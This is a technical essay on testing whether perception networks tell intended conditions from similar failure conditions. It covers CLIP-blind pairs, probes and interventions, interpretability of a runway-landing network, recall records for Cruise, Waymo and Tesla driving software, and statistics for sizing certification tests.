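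Engineers rarely know the two distributions, but they can use any classifier that reads the representation to get a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV) between them: TV ≥ 1 − m − f, where m is the share of failure conditions the classifier misses and f is the share of intended conditions it rejects. If a classifier misses 10% of new taxiways and rejects 5% of new runways, TV is at least 0.85, apart from sampling error. A classifier's failure is much weaker evidence that the distributions overlap, because a better classifier might separate them. The linear oracles that Li, Lu and colleagues trained had this weakness.

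Two representations can also be very close and still barely overlap. The overlap depends on how large the difference between them is compared with the ordinary variation among runways and among taxiways. Suppose one number in the representation follows a bell curve for each, averaging 0 for runways and 0.05 for taxiways. TV is 0.99 if both curves have a standard deviation of 0.01, but only 0.3 if both have a standard deviation of 0.065.

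### Pictures that CLIP encodes alike

CLIP is a dual encoder, trained to turn a picture and its caption into matching lists of numbers. Many vision-language models use its *image encoder* to process pictures. In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong and colleagues searched for different pictures to which this encoder gives similar lists. They compared the lists by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles.

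1. Take photographs from two large collections, ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics.
2. Encode each one with CLIP and with DINOv2, a network that learned from pictures without captions.
3. Keep pairs whose similarity is above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2.
4. Inspect these *CLIP-blind pairs* and write a simple question about what differs, such as whether a dog faces left or right.

The idea came from *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (2023), which looked for pairs of sentences that CLIP encodes alike although they describe different scenes. It found 2.1 million such pairs among about 617,000 examples from one collection. That is only about one in 89,000 possible pairs, so a search of this kind can produce plenty of test cases even when confusions are rare.

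Tong and colleagues wrote 300 questions about 150 pairs of pictures. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, so they would have answered both questions correctly for at least 91% of the pairs. Random guessing would do so for 25%. Of the models tested, all from 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than guessing, and GPT-4V was more than 50 percentage points behind people.

A companion test measured how well CLIP-style models themselves match pictures to captions, with 15 pairs for each of nine kinds of difference. The original CLIP got 19.3% of the pairs right. The best model got 39.3%, and the largest, with about 5 billion parameters, got 33.3%. Larger models and more training data helped with only two kinds, colour and the state of an object. On orientation, no model exceeded 26.7%.

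Some later encoders still have the problem. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) uses the same test and reports a score of 17.8% for the original CLIP, which is 24 of 135 pairs instead of 26. It cautions against drawing strong conclusions from the scores for each kind of pair, because a single pair changes them by 6.67 points. Among vision-language models, *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) used classic visual illusions and found that many current models keep the same answer after an edit changes the correct one. It lists poor representation as only one possible cause, along with low resolution and a habit of giving the usual answer.

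### Lost, or present but unused

Tong and colleagues suspected that the encoder caused the failures. Across the nine kinds of difference, the scores of two vision-language models built on CLIP correlated with CLIP's scores at more than 0.7. But nine data points is a small sample, and some kinds of difference may be hard for any system, which could also explain the correlation.

Li, Koh and Du (2024) tested the suspicion in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* by comparing CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model that uses CLIP's image encoder with the same frozen weights. In one task, each pair of pictures showed the same two objects in swapped positions, and the system had to choose between "left of" and "right of".

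| System | What it reads from the encoder | Pictures right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | one summary of the picture | 49.0% | 1.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 576 patches of the picture | 96.6% | 93.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, retrained | 576 patches | 84.5% | 68.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, retrained | one summary | 44.2% | 8.7% |
| Guessing | nothing | 50.0% | 25.0% |

CLIP was right on half the pictures but hardly any of the pairs, so it almost always gave the same answer to both pictures in a pair. The encoder's patch features still contained the difference between the pictures, and LLaVA-1.5 could use it. An engineer who had tested only CLIP's answers might have replaced the encoder unnecessarily.

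An earlier version of the study, *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings*, reports that CLIP's embeddings of the left and right pictures had an average similarity above 0.99. It concludes that such similarity is not always the main cause of failure. The high similarity is reasonable, because two pictures of the same mug and plate share nearly everything except their arrangement. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) likewise argues that pictures with opposite labels can have enough else in common to justify high similarity.

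However, CLIP computes similarity from the summary, whereas LLaVA-1.5 uses the patches, so LLaVA-1.5's success doesn't show that the summary preserved the difference. The retrained version that used only the summary failed, which suggests that the difference was missing or hard to extract there. Whether a difference is available to the next step therefore depends on which of the network's numbers that step uses.

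The final comparison between image and text can also cause errors. CLIP scores a caption by its cosine similarity to the image, and *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues from geometry that no such score can correctly handle which property belongs to which object, where things are, and negation. The paper proposes keeping the trained encoders but comparing every word with every image patch.

A model may detect a detail in a picture and still answer a question about it wrongly. In *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) chose 101 pictures with the help of CLIP-blind pairs and asked about the same detail in several ways. GPT-4o described the detail correctly in 84.2% of the pictures but answered only 60.4% of the yes/no questions correctly. When GPT-4V had to describe the detail before answering, its yes/no score rose from 28.7% to 52.5%. However, the right answer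 to every yes/no question was "no", so a model that always said "no" would have scored 100%, and part of the gap may reflect a tendency to say "yes".

### Why training discards differences

Training favors only the distinctions that help a network predict the labels. Suppose a landing network computes one number for the shape of a strip and another for whether the strip has a painted cross. If no training picture contains a cross, the second number never improves a prediction. Many engineers also use *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. If each step removes 0.1% of the weight on the second number and nothing restores it, less than 0.005% of that weight remains after 10,000 steps.

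Captions also omit details. "A dog on a beach" fits the picture whichever way the dog faces, so CLIP rarely had to record the direction. CLIP's patches show that some unused differences survive training, but the objective doesn't ensure that any particular one will.

*Distance-preserving* training adds such protection. It requires the representation h to satisfy

a‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖h(u) − h(v)‖ ≤ b‖u − v‖

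for any two inputs u and v, with a above 0. The lower limit keeps different inputs apart, and the upper limit prevents small changes from having huge effects.

One way to achieve this is to use *residual blocks*, which output u + g(u), the input plus a correction. Engineers restrict g so that any two of its outputs differ by at most c times as much as their inputs, with c below 1. Any two outputs of the whole block then differ by at least 1 − c times as much as their inputs. Engineers enforce the limit on g through *spectral normalisation*, which rescales each layer's weights according to the most that the layer can stretch any difference.

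The guarantee weakens with depth. Ten blocks with c = 0.5 are guaranteed to preserve only 0.5¹⁰ of the original distance, about 0.1%. With c = 0.1 the figure is 35%, but each block can then change its input only slightly. The guarantee also can't cover every possible picture if the network compresses its input. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and no continuous function can give every such picture a different summary of only 384 numbers.

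The preserved distance is also measured between pixels, which creates another problem. In Jacobsen and colleagues' pictures, turning a tennis ball into a strawberry changed the pixels less than an alteration that people could hardly see. A representation that preserves these distances retains information about the cross on the runway, but only as a small difference among larger, harmless ones. Engineers still have to find a good detector, even though the total variation limit may no longer rule one out.

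Training can also teach the model to respond to the difference between intended conditions and similar ones. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* recommends an objective that requires the model to reverse its answer when the relevant detail reverses. The objective covers only details that someone has specified.

Another option is to add a second encoder, since the limit for one representation doesn't apply to a system that uses two. Tong and colleagues mixed DINOv2's features into LLaVA. Increasing the share of DINOv2 features improved answers about visual details up to a point but made the model worse at following instructions. Alternating patches from the two encoders improved the answers without weakening the model's ability to follow instructions.

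### What a probe shows

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on the representation of a frozen network. If it separates new x cases from new y cases, the representation contains the difference between them. Like any other classifier, a probe gives a lower bound on TV.

The network's output may still not depend on the difference. Suppose a landing network's representation contains a number that is 1 when the runway has a cross on it, marking it as closed, and 0 otherwise, but the final step gives this number a weight of zero. A probe would identify closed runways perfectly, even though the network would output "runway" for all of them.

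*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared several vision-language models with direct readouts of their own image encoders on tasks such as judging depth. The models did far worse than the readouts, and their answers dropped to near chance. Fu and colleagues report that probes at every layer stayed about as accurate as the encoder. The information therefore passed through the whole model without determining the answer.

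A probe can also rely on a spurious feature. If all the closed runways in its training set are wet, it may detect water instead of closure. Engineers can check for this by testing the probe on dry closed runways and wet open ones. They can also train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it learns those too, its success on the real labels may come more from its own capacity than from the network's representation.

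### Changing the representation

To test whether the output depends on a difference, engineers can change the representation and leave the picture alone. Let h be the representation of a runway, h_y that of the matching taxiway, and d a direction of length 1 that a probe uses to separate them. The engineers replace the runway's value along d with the taxiway's:

h′ = h + [(h_y − h)·d] d

If the network now reports "taxiway", its output depends on that direction, at least for this pair. The engineers should find d on one set of pictures, make the swap on another, and then repeat the test with changes of the same size in random directions. If the random changes also alter the answer, the network may simply be sensitive to any disturbance.

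This kind of test, called a *causal intervention*, can give false negatives and false positives. The network may store the difference in two places, so removing one copy has no effect. The altered representation may also be one that no real picture would produce, so the network's response to it may have little to do with its normal behaviour.

In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues disabled parts of the *attention* in three vision-language models. Attention is the mechanism through which a model combines information from different positions. They found that CLIP's features, despite their known limitations, contain meaning that the language model can read directly. This intervention could support a claim about what the model needs, which a probe alone could not.

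### Probes under new conditions

A probe that warns of failure is useful only if it works in conditions that differ from its training data. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested this on OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. The robot attempted five simulated tasks 20 times each. When a black rectangle covered part of every image, its successes fell from 57 to 17 out of 100.

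The researchers trained probes on three of OpenVLA's 32 layers to detect the steps just before a failure. Within failed runs, the best probe separated the last 15 steps before the failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. Probes on the other two layers scored 0.952 and 0.801. A simpler warning sign, disagreement between the actions OpenVLA produced for slightly altered copies of an image, scored 0.496, which is no better than chance.

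The best probe did much worse when the images were shifted sideways or up and down instead of covered, with an AUROC of 0.689 without retraining. This is above chance, so the probe probably didn't detect only the black rectangle, but it might have detected poor images in general. Changing the colour of the images caused no failures, so there were none for the probe to detect.

Two problems weaken even the 0.972 result. The test runs had the same tasks, starting positions and random seed as the runs used to train the probe. The probe may also have detected how far the task had progressed. When a run failed without a specific error, the researchers recorded the failure at the time limit, so elapsed time alone would have ranked the steps of those runs perfectly. Mahato and Ren acknowledge both problems and claim only that the activations separate the steps in retrospect.

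The warnings were also frequent. With the threshold set so that 5% of the steps in undisturbed runs exceeded it, the best probe started 3.32 warnings per undisturbed run. Some of these may have been justified, since the robot often fails without any disturbance. But with that many warnings, an operator has little reason to take each one seriously.

Mahato and Ren never altered the activations, so they don't claim to have found the cause of the failures. To make that claim, they would require an intervention that changes the robot's actions and results on new tasks in the predicted direction, while random changes of the same size do not.

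### Looking for the runway inside a landing network

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) inspected a network that locates the four corners of a runway. European aviation guidance calls for evidence about how a system internally represents its situation, and they wanted to show what this evidence could look like.

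The network divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. A simple final step gives each patch a weight for each runway corner, then estimates the corner's position as the weighted average of the patches' positions. This step is too small to contribute much to identifying the runway, so the patch descriptions must already contain the features that identify it. The median error on test images was 1.9 pixels, but the mean was 4.4 because the network did badly on some obscured or partly visible runways.

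#### Content and style

The 384 numbers have no obvious individual meanings. The researchers therefore looked for *atoms*, directions that could each correspond to one recognisable feature:

1. Collect about 237,000 lists of 384 numbers from 47,472 images.
2. Find 512 atoms such that a combination of only eight comes close to each list. These combinations accounted for over 90% of the variation.
3. Measure how often each atom is active in each of the four image sources: a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two collections of satellite pictures.
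4. Divide the standard deviation of the four rates by their mean. Call the half of the atoms with the lowest results *content* and the other half *style*.

An atom active in 10%, 11%, 9% and 10% of patches has a ratio of 0.07. One active in 30%, 2%, 1% and 3% has a ratio of 1.35 and probably responds to the look of the first source. In the examples shown, content atoms responded to runway markings, tarmac edges and the horizon, while style atoms responded to textures and rendering artefacts.

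They then estimated how much the final step relies on each atom by multiplying the atom's influence on that step by its average strength. Content atoms accounted for 82% of the total, which supports the claim that the network mainly uses features common to all four sources.

The 82% figure has two weaknesses as evidence of quality. The share for content atoms was 80% even in a version of the network without pretraining, which had a median error of 3.2 pixels. The calculation may also favour content atoms, because an atom that is often active gets a higher reliance score and can more easily have a low ratio. A final step with random weights would show how much of the 82% comes from the method.

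#### An alarm for missing features

Valentin and colleagues call an input *out-of-model-scope* if the representation lacks the content features on which the output relies. Their detector computes the probability that an image is in scope as

p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s = b + Σ β_j a_j.

Here a_j is 1 if atom j is active in a summary of the image and 0 otherwise. The starting value b can't be positive, and no weight β_j can be negative. The detector therefore rejects an image unless enough of the right atoms are active. With b = −3 and two active atoms that each have weight 2, p is 73%, but with no active atoms it is 5%.

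The training method also favours using few atoms. In the main example, the detector used 34 of the 512 atoms, and 78% of these were content atoms. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.96 on held-out images.

The test set was artificial. The x images showed the runway, and the researchers made the y images by cropping similar pictures so that all four runway corners lay outside the frame. The result shows that the detector can identify images where the runway's corners are missing, which is useful if the camera points the wrong way. A taxiway is a harder case because it also has tarmac edges and painted lines.

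A closed runway would be even harder to detect. Its edges and markings remain visible, so the atoms for them may all be active. No weight is negative, so an atom that responded to the cross marking the closure could lower the score and trigger an alarm only indirectly, for example by displacing other atoms from the eight that describe the image.

#### When all four sources share the same flaw

The content label means only that an atom is about equally common in four sources of images. If all four sources show clear skies, an atom for clear sky gets a ratio near zero and counts as content, as Valentin and colleagues acknowledge. An atom for a long grey strip in the middle of the picture would also count as content if none of the sources included an approach towards a taxiway. The network could then rely almost entirely on atoms labelled content and still mistake every taxiway for a runway.

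The method can also mislabel a relevant feature. If one source covers more airports with a particular kind of marking, the method may label the atom for that marking as style. Because it splits the atoms at the median, it also labels half of them as content in any network, even one that has learned nothing about runways.

More sources would help only if they differ in the suspect feature. A direct test of whether the network relies on an atom would remove the atom's contribution and measure how far the predicted corners move. Valentin and colleagues leave this test to future work. It would not show whether the atom responds to runways or to something that appears with them in every source.

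### What matching behaviour leaves open

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, explain why better measurements of the same kind can't close that gap. They write about scientists who train a network to predict something, explain how the network works, and then conclude that the world works the same way. Reliable predictions show that the network's answers match the outcomes, and a faithful explanation shows what the network computes, but neither shows that the features the network uses are the ones that produce the outcomes.

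Their strongest case is a pair of networks that give the right answer for every possible input, though only one works the way the world does. Both can also have a perfectly faithful explanation, so the accuracy of a network's predictions and the faithfulness of its explanation can't show which one shares the world's structure.

This is a serious problem for a scientist who wants to discover a mechanism, but not for an engineer who only has to verify that a network distinguishes the two conditions. If both networks answer correctly for every runway and every taxiway, both can distinguish runways from taxiways. Vandenburgh's model with the irrelevant input b was harmless for the same reason.

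Another of their cases is more troubling for verification. Suppose one network detects a disease from signs of illness in X-rays and another from how the patient is positioned, and position matches illness in every population anyone can test. As with the tank detector and the weather detector, more data of the same kind can't separate the two networks, because it never includes a patient who is ill but positioned like a healthy person.

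Researchers can create that patient by editing signs of disease into an X-ray without changing the position, or find one at a hospital that positions everyone the same way. DeGrave and colleagues did something similar with their Covid detectors. They swapped the text marker between a positive and a negative X-ray, which changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. Oh and Jin accept that this showed the networks relied on the marker, but argue that the researchers needed to know beforehand that a marker isn't a symptom.

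Building the right structure into a network from the start can prevent it from using position in place of disease, but the designers have to supply the knowledge of which features to allow.

For the landing network, the engineers have this knowledge, because people decide what makes a strip a runway. If removing the atom for runway markings moves the predicted corners, the network relies on that atom. To find out whether the atom responds to the markings or to something that accompanies them, the engineers need pictures that show one without the other, such as a runway with worn-out markings and a taxiway with runway markings painted on it.

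## Failures recorded in deployed systems

A car on a public road meets conditions that nobody chose to include in a test set. When driverless software fails in one of them, its developer may have to explain the failure to a regulator, which in the United States is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Many of NHTSA's records concern *recalls*, in which a company declares a safety defect and says how it will fix it. For software, the fix is usually an update.

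### A frontal collision treated as a side collision

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, used software to decide what its cars should do after a collision. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car often pulled over out of traffic but sometimes stayed where it was, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The intended condition for pulling over was a collision after which the car could move safely, such as a knock from a car alongside. The similar condition where the software could fail was a collision that left a person on the ground in the car's path, because any movement can injure them further.

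On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The car braked hard and steered right but still hit her, then stopped. Its software classified the impact as coming from the side, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres).

Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the technical cause, found that the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle before the impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). A test that scored only the recognition of pedestrians would have counted this as a success. Once she fell, most of her body except her legs was out of view of the car's lidar, a laser sensor that detects objects, as Carrier Management (2024) reports. The error came in a later step,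 when the system had to work out what kind of collision had happened.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describes a second error, found by Exponent. The car had misjudged its location and did not register that it was already in the lane beside the kerb. With the correct location, it might have had no reason to pull over, even after a side collision.

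Cruise didn't state in its recall filing which kinds of collision it had tested before October 2023, although the collision software had been in use for two years. After the collision that month, Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving records and simulating similar collisions. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet that drives 5 million miles has a 61% chance of having no such collision if the rate is one per 10 million miles, and a 95% chance if it is one per 100 million. Ordinary driving was therefore unlikely to reveal the problem, but Cruise could simulate it once the company knew what to look for.

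Cruise's estimate combines how often people end up on the ground in front of a car with how often the software then responds wrongly, so it is not a miss rate. If people end up there rarely enough, the software could respond wrongly every time and the estimate would still fall in that range.

Cruise updated the software and said that the new version would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. Software that keeps the car stationary after every collision would have done the same, but it would also leave the car blocking traffic after a scraped door. The filing gives no results for collisions after which the car should pull over, so it doesn't show that the new version can tell them from collisions after which the car should stay where it is.

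### A stopped school bus treated as a blocked one

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In the intended condition, the car is blocking a bus and should move on. In the similar condition, a school bus has stopped for children, with its red lights flashing or its stop arm (a hinged stop sign) extended, and the car has to wait.

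In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its signals were still active. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software had concluded that the car might be blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, so it moved the car out of the way.

The rule about priority vehicles existed before the failures, which began with a software release dated 20 August 2025. That release changed how the system predicts what other road users are about to do, so good results from an earlier release would have been weak evidence about it. A landing network needs new tests after retraining for the same reason. The filing doesn't list the tests that the August release had passed.

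Waymo found the first known case, from 22 September, through its own monitoring. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all 3,067 affected cars so that waiting for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way. It told NHTSA that it had validated the update before installing it, but gave no test results. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

Violations continued after Waymo's 5 November assurance about software updates. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter in which the school district of Austin, Texas, reported 19 incidents, five of them after that assurance. Waymo did not finish installing the fix until 17 November, so some of the cars in those five incidents may not have had it yet.

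That can't explain an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, describes in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software had reasonably abstained when uncertain, but the person it relied on gave the wrong answer. On Melchior's account, the method includes that person, so a test of the software alone would leave out part of what has to tell the conditions apart.

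The NTSB was still investigating why a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus and called its account preliminary, although School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) presents the cause as settled in its headline.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is only weak evidence that the fix worked, because the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices it.

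### Closed freeway lanes treated as open ones

A series of Waymo failures on freeways in 2026 shows how a fix can leave similar conditions uncovered. The intended condition is an open freeway, where the car should steer around hazards, and the failure condition is a closed lane or ramp.

The first two rows of the table come from Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The third comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which reports the recall of all 4,488 driverless vehicles. The incident counts come from *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a summary of the filing by the car-news site AutoSpies.

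| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six times, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars respond to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, then recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software in June |
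| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven further incidents with closed lanes | Stopped all freeway trips and issued a second recall |

The closures took different forms. In Phoenix the cars missed signs at a ramp, and in the Bay Area they crossed a line of cones from the next lane. AutoSpies links the autumn recall to another construction zone and to a car that tried to get around a police roadblock. A system that handles one kind of closure can still fail on another. The June remedy included operational changes for planned construction zones, which would be little help with an unannounced roadblock.

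Waymo told NHTSA that the cars had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zones. The June update attempted to fix both problems by changing the cars' priorities and improving their perception. It also made the car slow down when the software detected that it might be in a construction zone, which could reduce the danger even when the software wasn't certain. The filing doesn't list the kinds of closure Waymo had tested before April or those it used to check the update. Waymo's cars resumed freeway trips on 25 June, and the recorded failures started again in October.

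Stopping freeway trips works immediately because it shrinks the car's operational design domain. Waymo had already taken a similar step after a defect that could let cars slow down and then drive into standing water. Its interim remedy was to tighten the weather limits and change the maps, according to NHTSA (2026). Such restrictions protect people, but they are not evidence that the software has become better at recognising a closed lane or a flooded road.

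Waymo's other recall on the same day concerned police hand signals. According to AutoSpies' summary, an officer waved a car to a stop on 8 May 2026, passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved off and collided with another vehicle. As with the school buses, the car stopped correctly but moved off too soon. How engineers describe a defect affects which similar conditions they test. If they had described the school bus defect as "drives past school buses", they would have tested more buses, whereas "sets off before the signal to wait has ended" would have prompted them to test signals from police officers and crossing guards too.

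### Poor visibility treated as adequate

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, controls the car while a human driver watches the road. Tesla's cars used to have radar as well as cameras, but in mid-2021 the company began to rely on cameras alone. It then added a detector that should recognise when the cameras' view is no longer good enough. FSD can continue while the view is adequate, but if glare, fog or dust degrades it too much, the system has to warn the driver in time to take over.

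NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA found more crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of those, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The two failures are especially dangerous together because the driver gets little or no warning when the car fails to detect something in its path.

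How early the system detects poor visibility matters as much as whether it detects it. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels 28 metres in a second, so few drivers could use an alert that came one second before a crash. A test that checks only whether an alert occurred would still count that alert as a success. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) therefore asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it first comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver.

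The same request shows how little the public record contains about earlier testing. NHTSA asked Tesla for any validation in poor visibility from before and after the switch to cameras alone. It also asked for the test records behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considered relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Radar had given the car a second source of information. Without it, a detector has to recognise fog or glare from the same camera images that they degrade.

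Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from November 2023. By its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also announced a way of processing camera signals that it says eliminates degradation from glare. But dust or fog can hide a vehicle even from a camera that handles glare well, so the system would need separate tests in those conditions. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the updated system or which cars had it. The agency then extended the inquiry to about 3.2 million vehicles and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation (NHTSA, 2026).

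### From a count to a rate

One well-documented incident is enough to establish that a system can fail in a particular condition. The number of incidents establishes much less. Suppose that a fleet meets y on E occasions, that its miss rate is m, and that somebody records a share r of the misses. Then

expected number of recorded incidents = E × m × r.

Twenty recorded incidents could come from a system that missed 0.1% of 20,000 encounters, with every miss recorded, or from one that missed 10% of 400 encounters, with half the misses recorded. A verifier would probably accept the first system and reject the second.

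Companies can often supply the distance their cars have driven, but this is only a substitute for E. NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage by vehicle model and driving mode. Those figures would show how far people drove with FSD, but not how much of that distance was in fog or glare. For the school buses, the relevant number is how often Waymo's cars encountered a bus with its signals on.

The same gap affects comparisons with people. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer is confident that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. School Bus Fleet mentions thousands of violations in Austin in one school year, most of them by people. But people also drive past far more buses, so the raw counts don't show whether Waymo is right, though it may well be. If people committed 3,000 violations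 in a million encounters and Waymo's cars committed 20 in 2,000, the cars' rate would be more than three times as high. If the cars had 20,000 encounters instead, their rate would be a third of the human rate.

### Which failures leave a record

The share r depends on how the cars are monitored. The bus in the January incident carried cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms, so the district could document the violation. A district without such cameras might record very few violations, even if the cars behaved the same way. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

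Sometimes it is not known whether the system was in control. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in California and hit a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed this (Digital Trends, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, 2026). If FSD was engaged, this is the same kind of failure as Waymo's, but if it was not, the crash is not evidence about FSD.

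A company's account of an incident can also leave out the important part. After the San Francisco collision, Cruise told some regulators that its car had stopped after hitting the pedestrian but didn't mention that it had then dragged her, according to documents cited by Fortune (2024). California's motor-vehicle department claimed that Cruise had shown it a video of only part of the incident, according to Luu's summary of the later investigation. The omission concealed the software's error, which was to pull over after the collision. The collision itself may have been unavoidable, since the pedestrian was thrown in front of the car.

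Cruise commissioned that investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length, but Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that the report omits General Motors' internal discussions. The report is good evidence of what Cruise's staff said to each other, but weaker evidence that nothing else happened.

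Incident records also contain few false alarms. A car that waits behind a bus whose signals are off delays people, but this seldom leads to a citation or a recall. A fix that made the car stop for every bus could therefore reduce recorded incidents to zero while making the car worse at telling when it needs to stop. To detect this, engineers would have to look for needless stops in the fleet's driving logs.

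Even without such a side effect, a period with no recorded incidents can mislead. If a car misses 2% of school buses with active signals and somebody notices half of the misses, there is a 37% chance that the record will be empty after 100 encounters.

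## Certification: test numbers, safety cases and rules

One hundred encounters without an incident prove little, but engineers can calculate how many would be enough to support a given claim. If testing can't cover that many, the claim needs other evidence.

### How many failure cases a claim needs

Suppose engineers want to claim that a landing network's miss rate on taxiways is below a limit m₀, and the network gets all n test taxiways right. If its true miss rate were m₀ and the cases were independent, the chance of this clean result would be (1 − m₀)ⁿ. With a higher miss rate it would be smaller still. For 95% confidence, the engineers choose n so that this chance is at most 5%:

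(1 − m₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − m₀).

For a limit of 1%, n must be at least 298.1, so they need 299 taxiways. For small limits n is roughly 3/m₀, which means that a limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many cases. If the engineers allow one miss, they have to include the chance of exactly one:

(1 − m₀)ⁿ + n·m₀(1 − m₀)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss allowed |
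|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Miss rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The 95% confidence level means that a network with a miss rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing the 299-case test. The probability that a network that passed has a miss rate below 1% also depends on how good such networks usually are.

Allowing one miss takes more cases but lets good networks pass more often. A network with a true miss rate of 0.1% passes the 299-case test 74% of the time and the 473-case test 92% of the time. The engineers have to choose between the two tests beforehand, because if they run 299 cases and extend to 473 whenever they see one miss, a network with a miss rate of 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing at either stage.

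These cases turn up slowly in ordinary use, so engineers usually have to stage or simulate them. If one approach in 1,000 heads for a taxiway, collecting 299 such cases takes about 299,000 approaches, and collecting 2,995 takes about three million.

A longer list of alternatives also raises the number of test cases needed for each one. With 20 alternatives and a 5% chance of error on each, the chance of wrongly passing at least one could be as high as 64% if the tests are independent. To keep the overall chance below 5%, engineers can allow a 0.25% chance of error on each alternative. That takes 597 cases per alternative with no misses, or 11,940 in all. Cutting the allowed chance of error twentyfold only doubles the cases per alternative, because their number grows with the logarithm of the inverse of that chance.

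### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but pictures rarely are. If 299 pictures show only ten different taxiways, and the network recognises each taxiway either in all of its pictures or in none, the engineers have only ten independent cases. Ten cases without a miss support only the claim that the miss rate is below 26%.

The test cases also have to resemble the conditions of use. If a network handles 59 real taxiways and 3,000 simulated ones correctly, the real ones alone support an upper limit of 5% on its failure rate. The stricter limit of 0.1% applies only to simulated taxiways. To extend it to real taxiways, the engineers need separate evidence that the network responds to both kinds alike, for example from recorded approaches rebuilt in the simulator.

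Even a representative sample supports only a claim about average performance, which can hide failures in a rare condition such as a wet taxiway at dusk. The engineers could divide the conditions into boxes and test each one separately, but five parameters with four ranges each give 1,024 boxes. At 299 cases per box, they would need 306,176 cases for taxiways alone.

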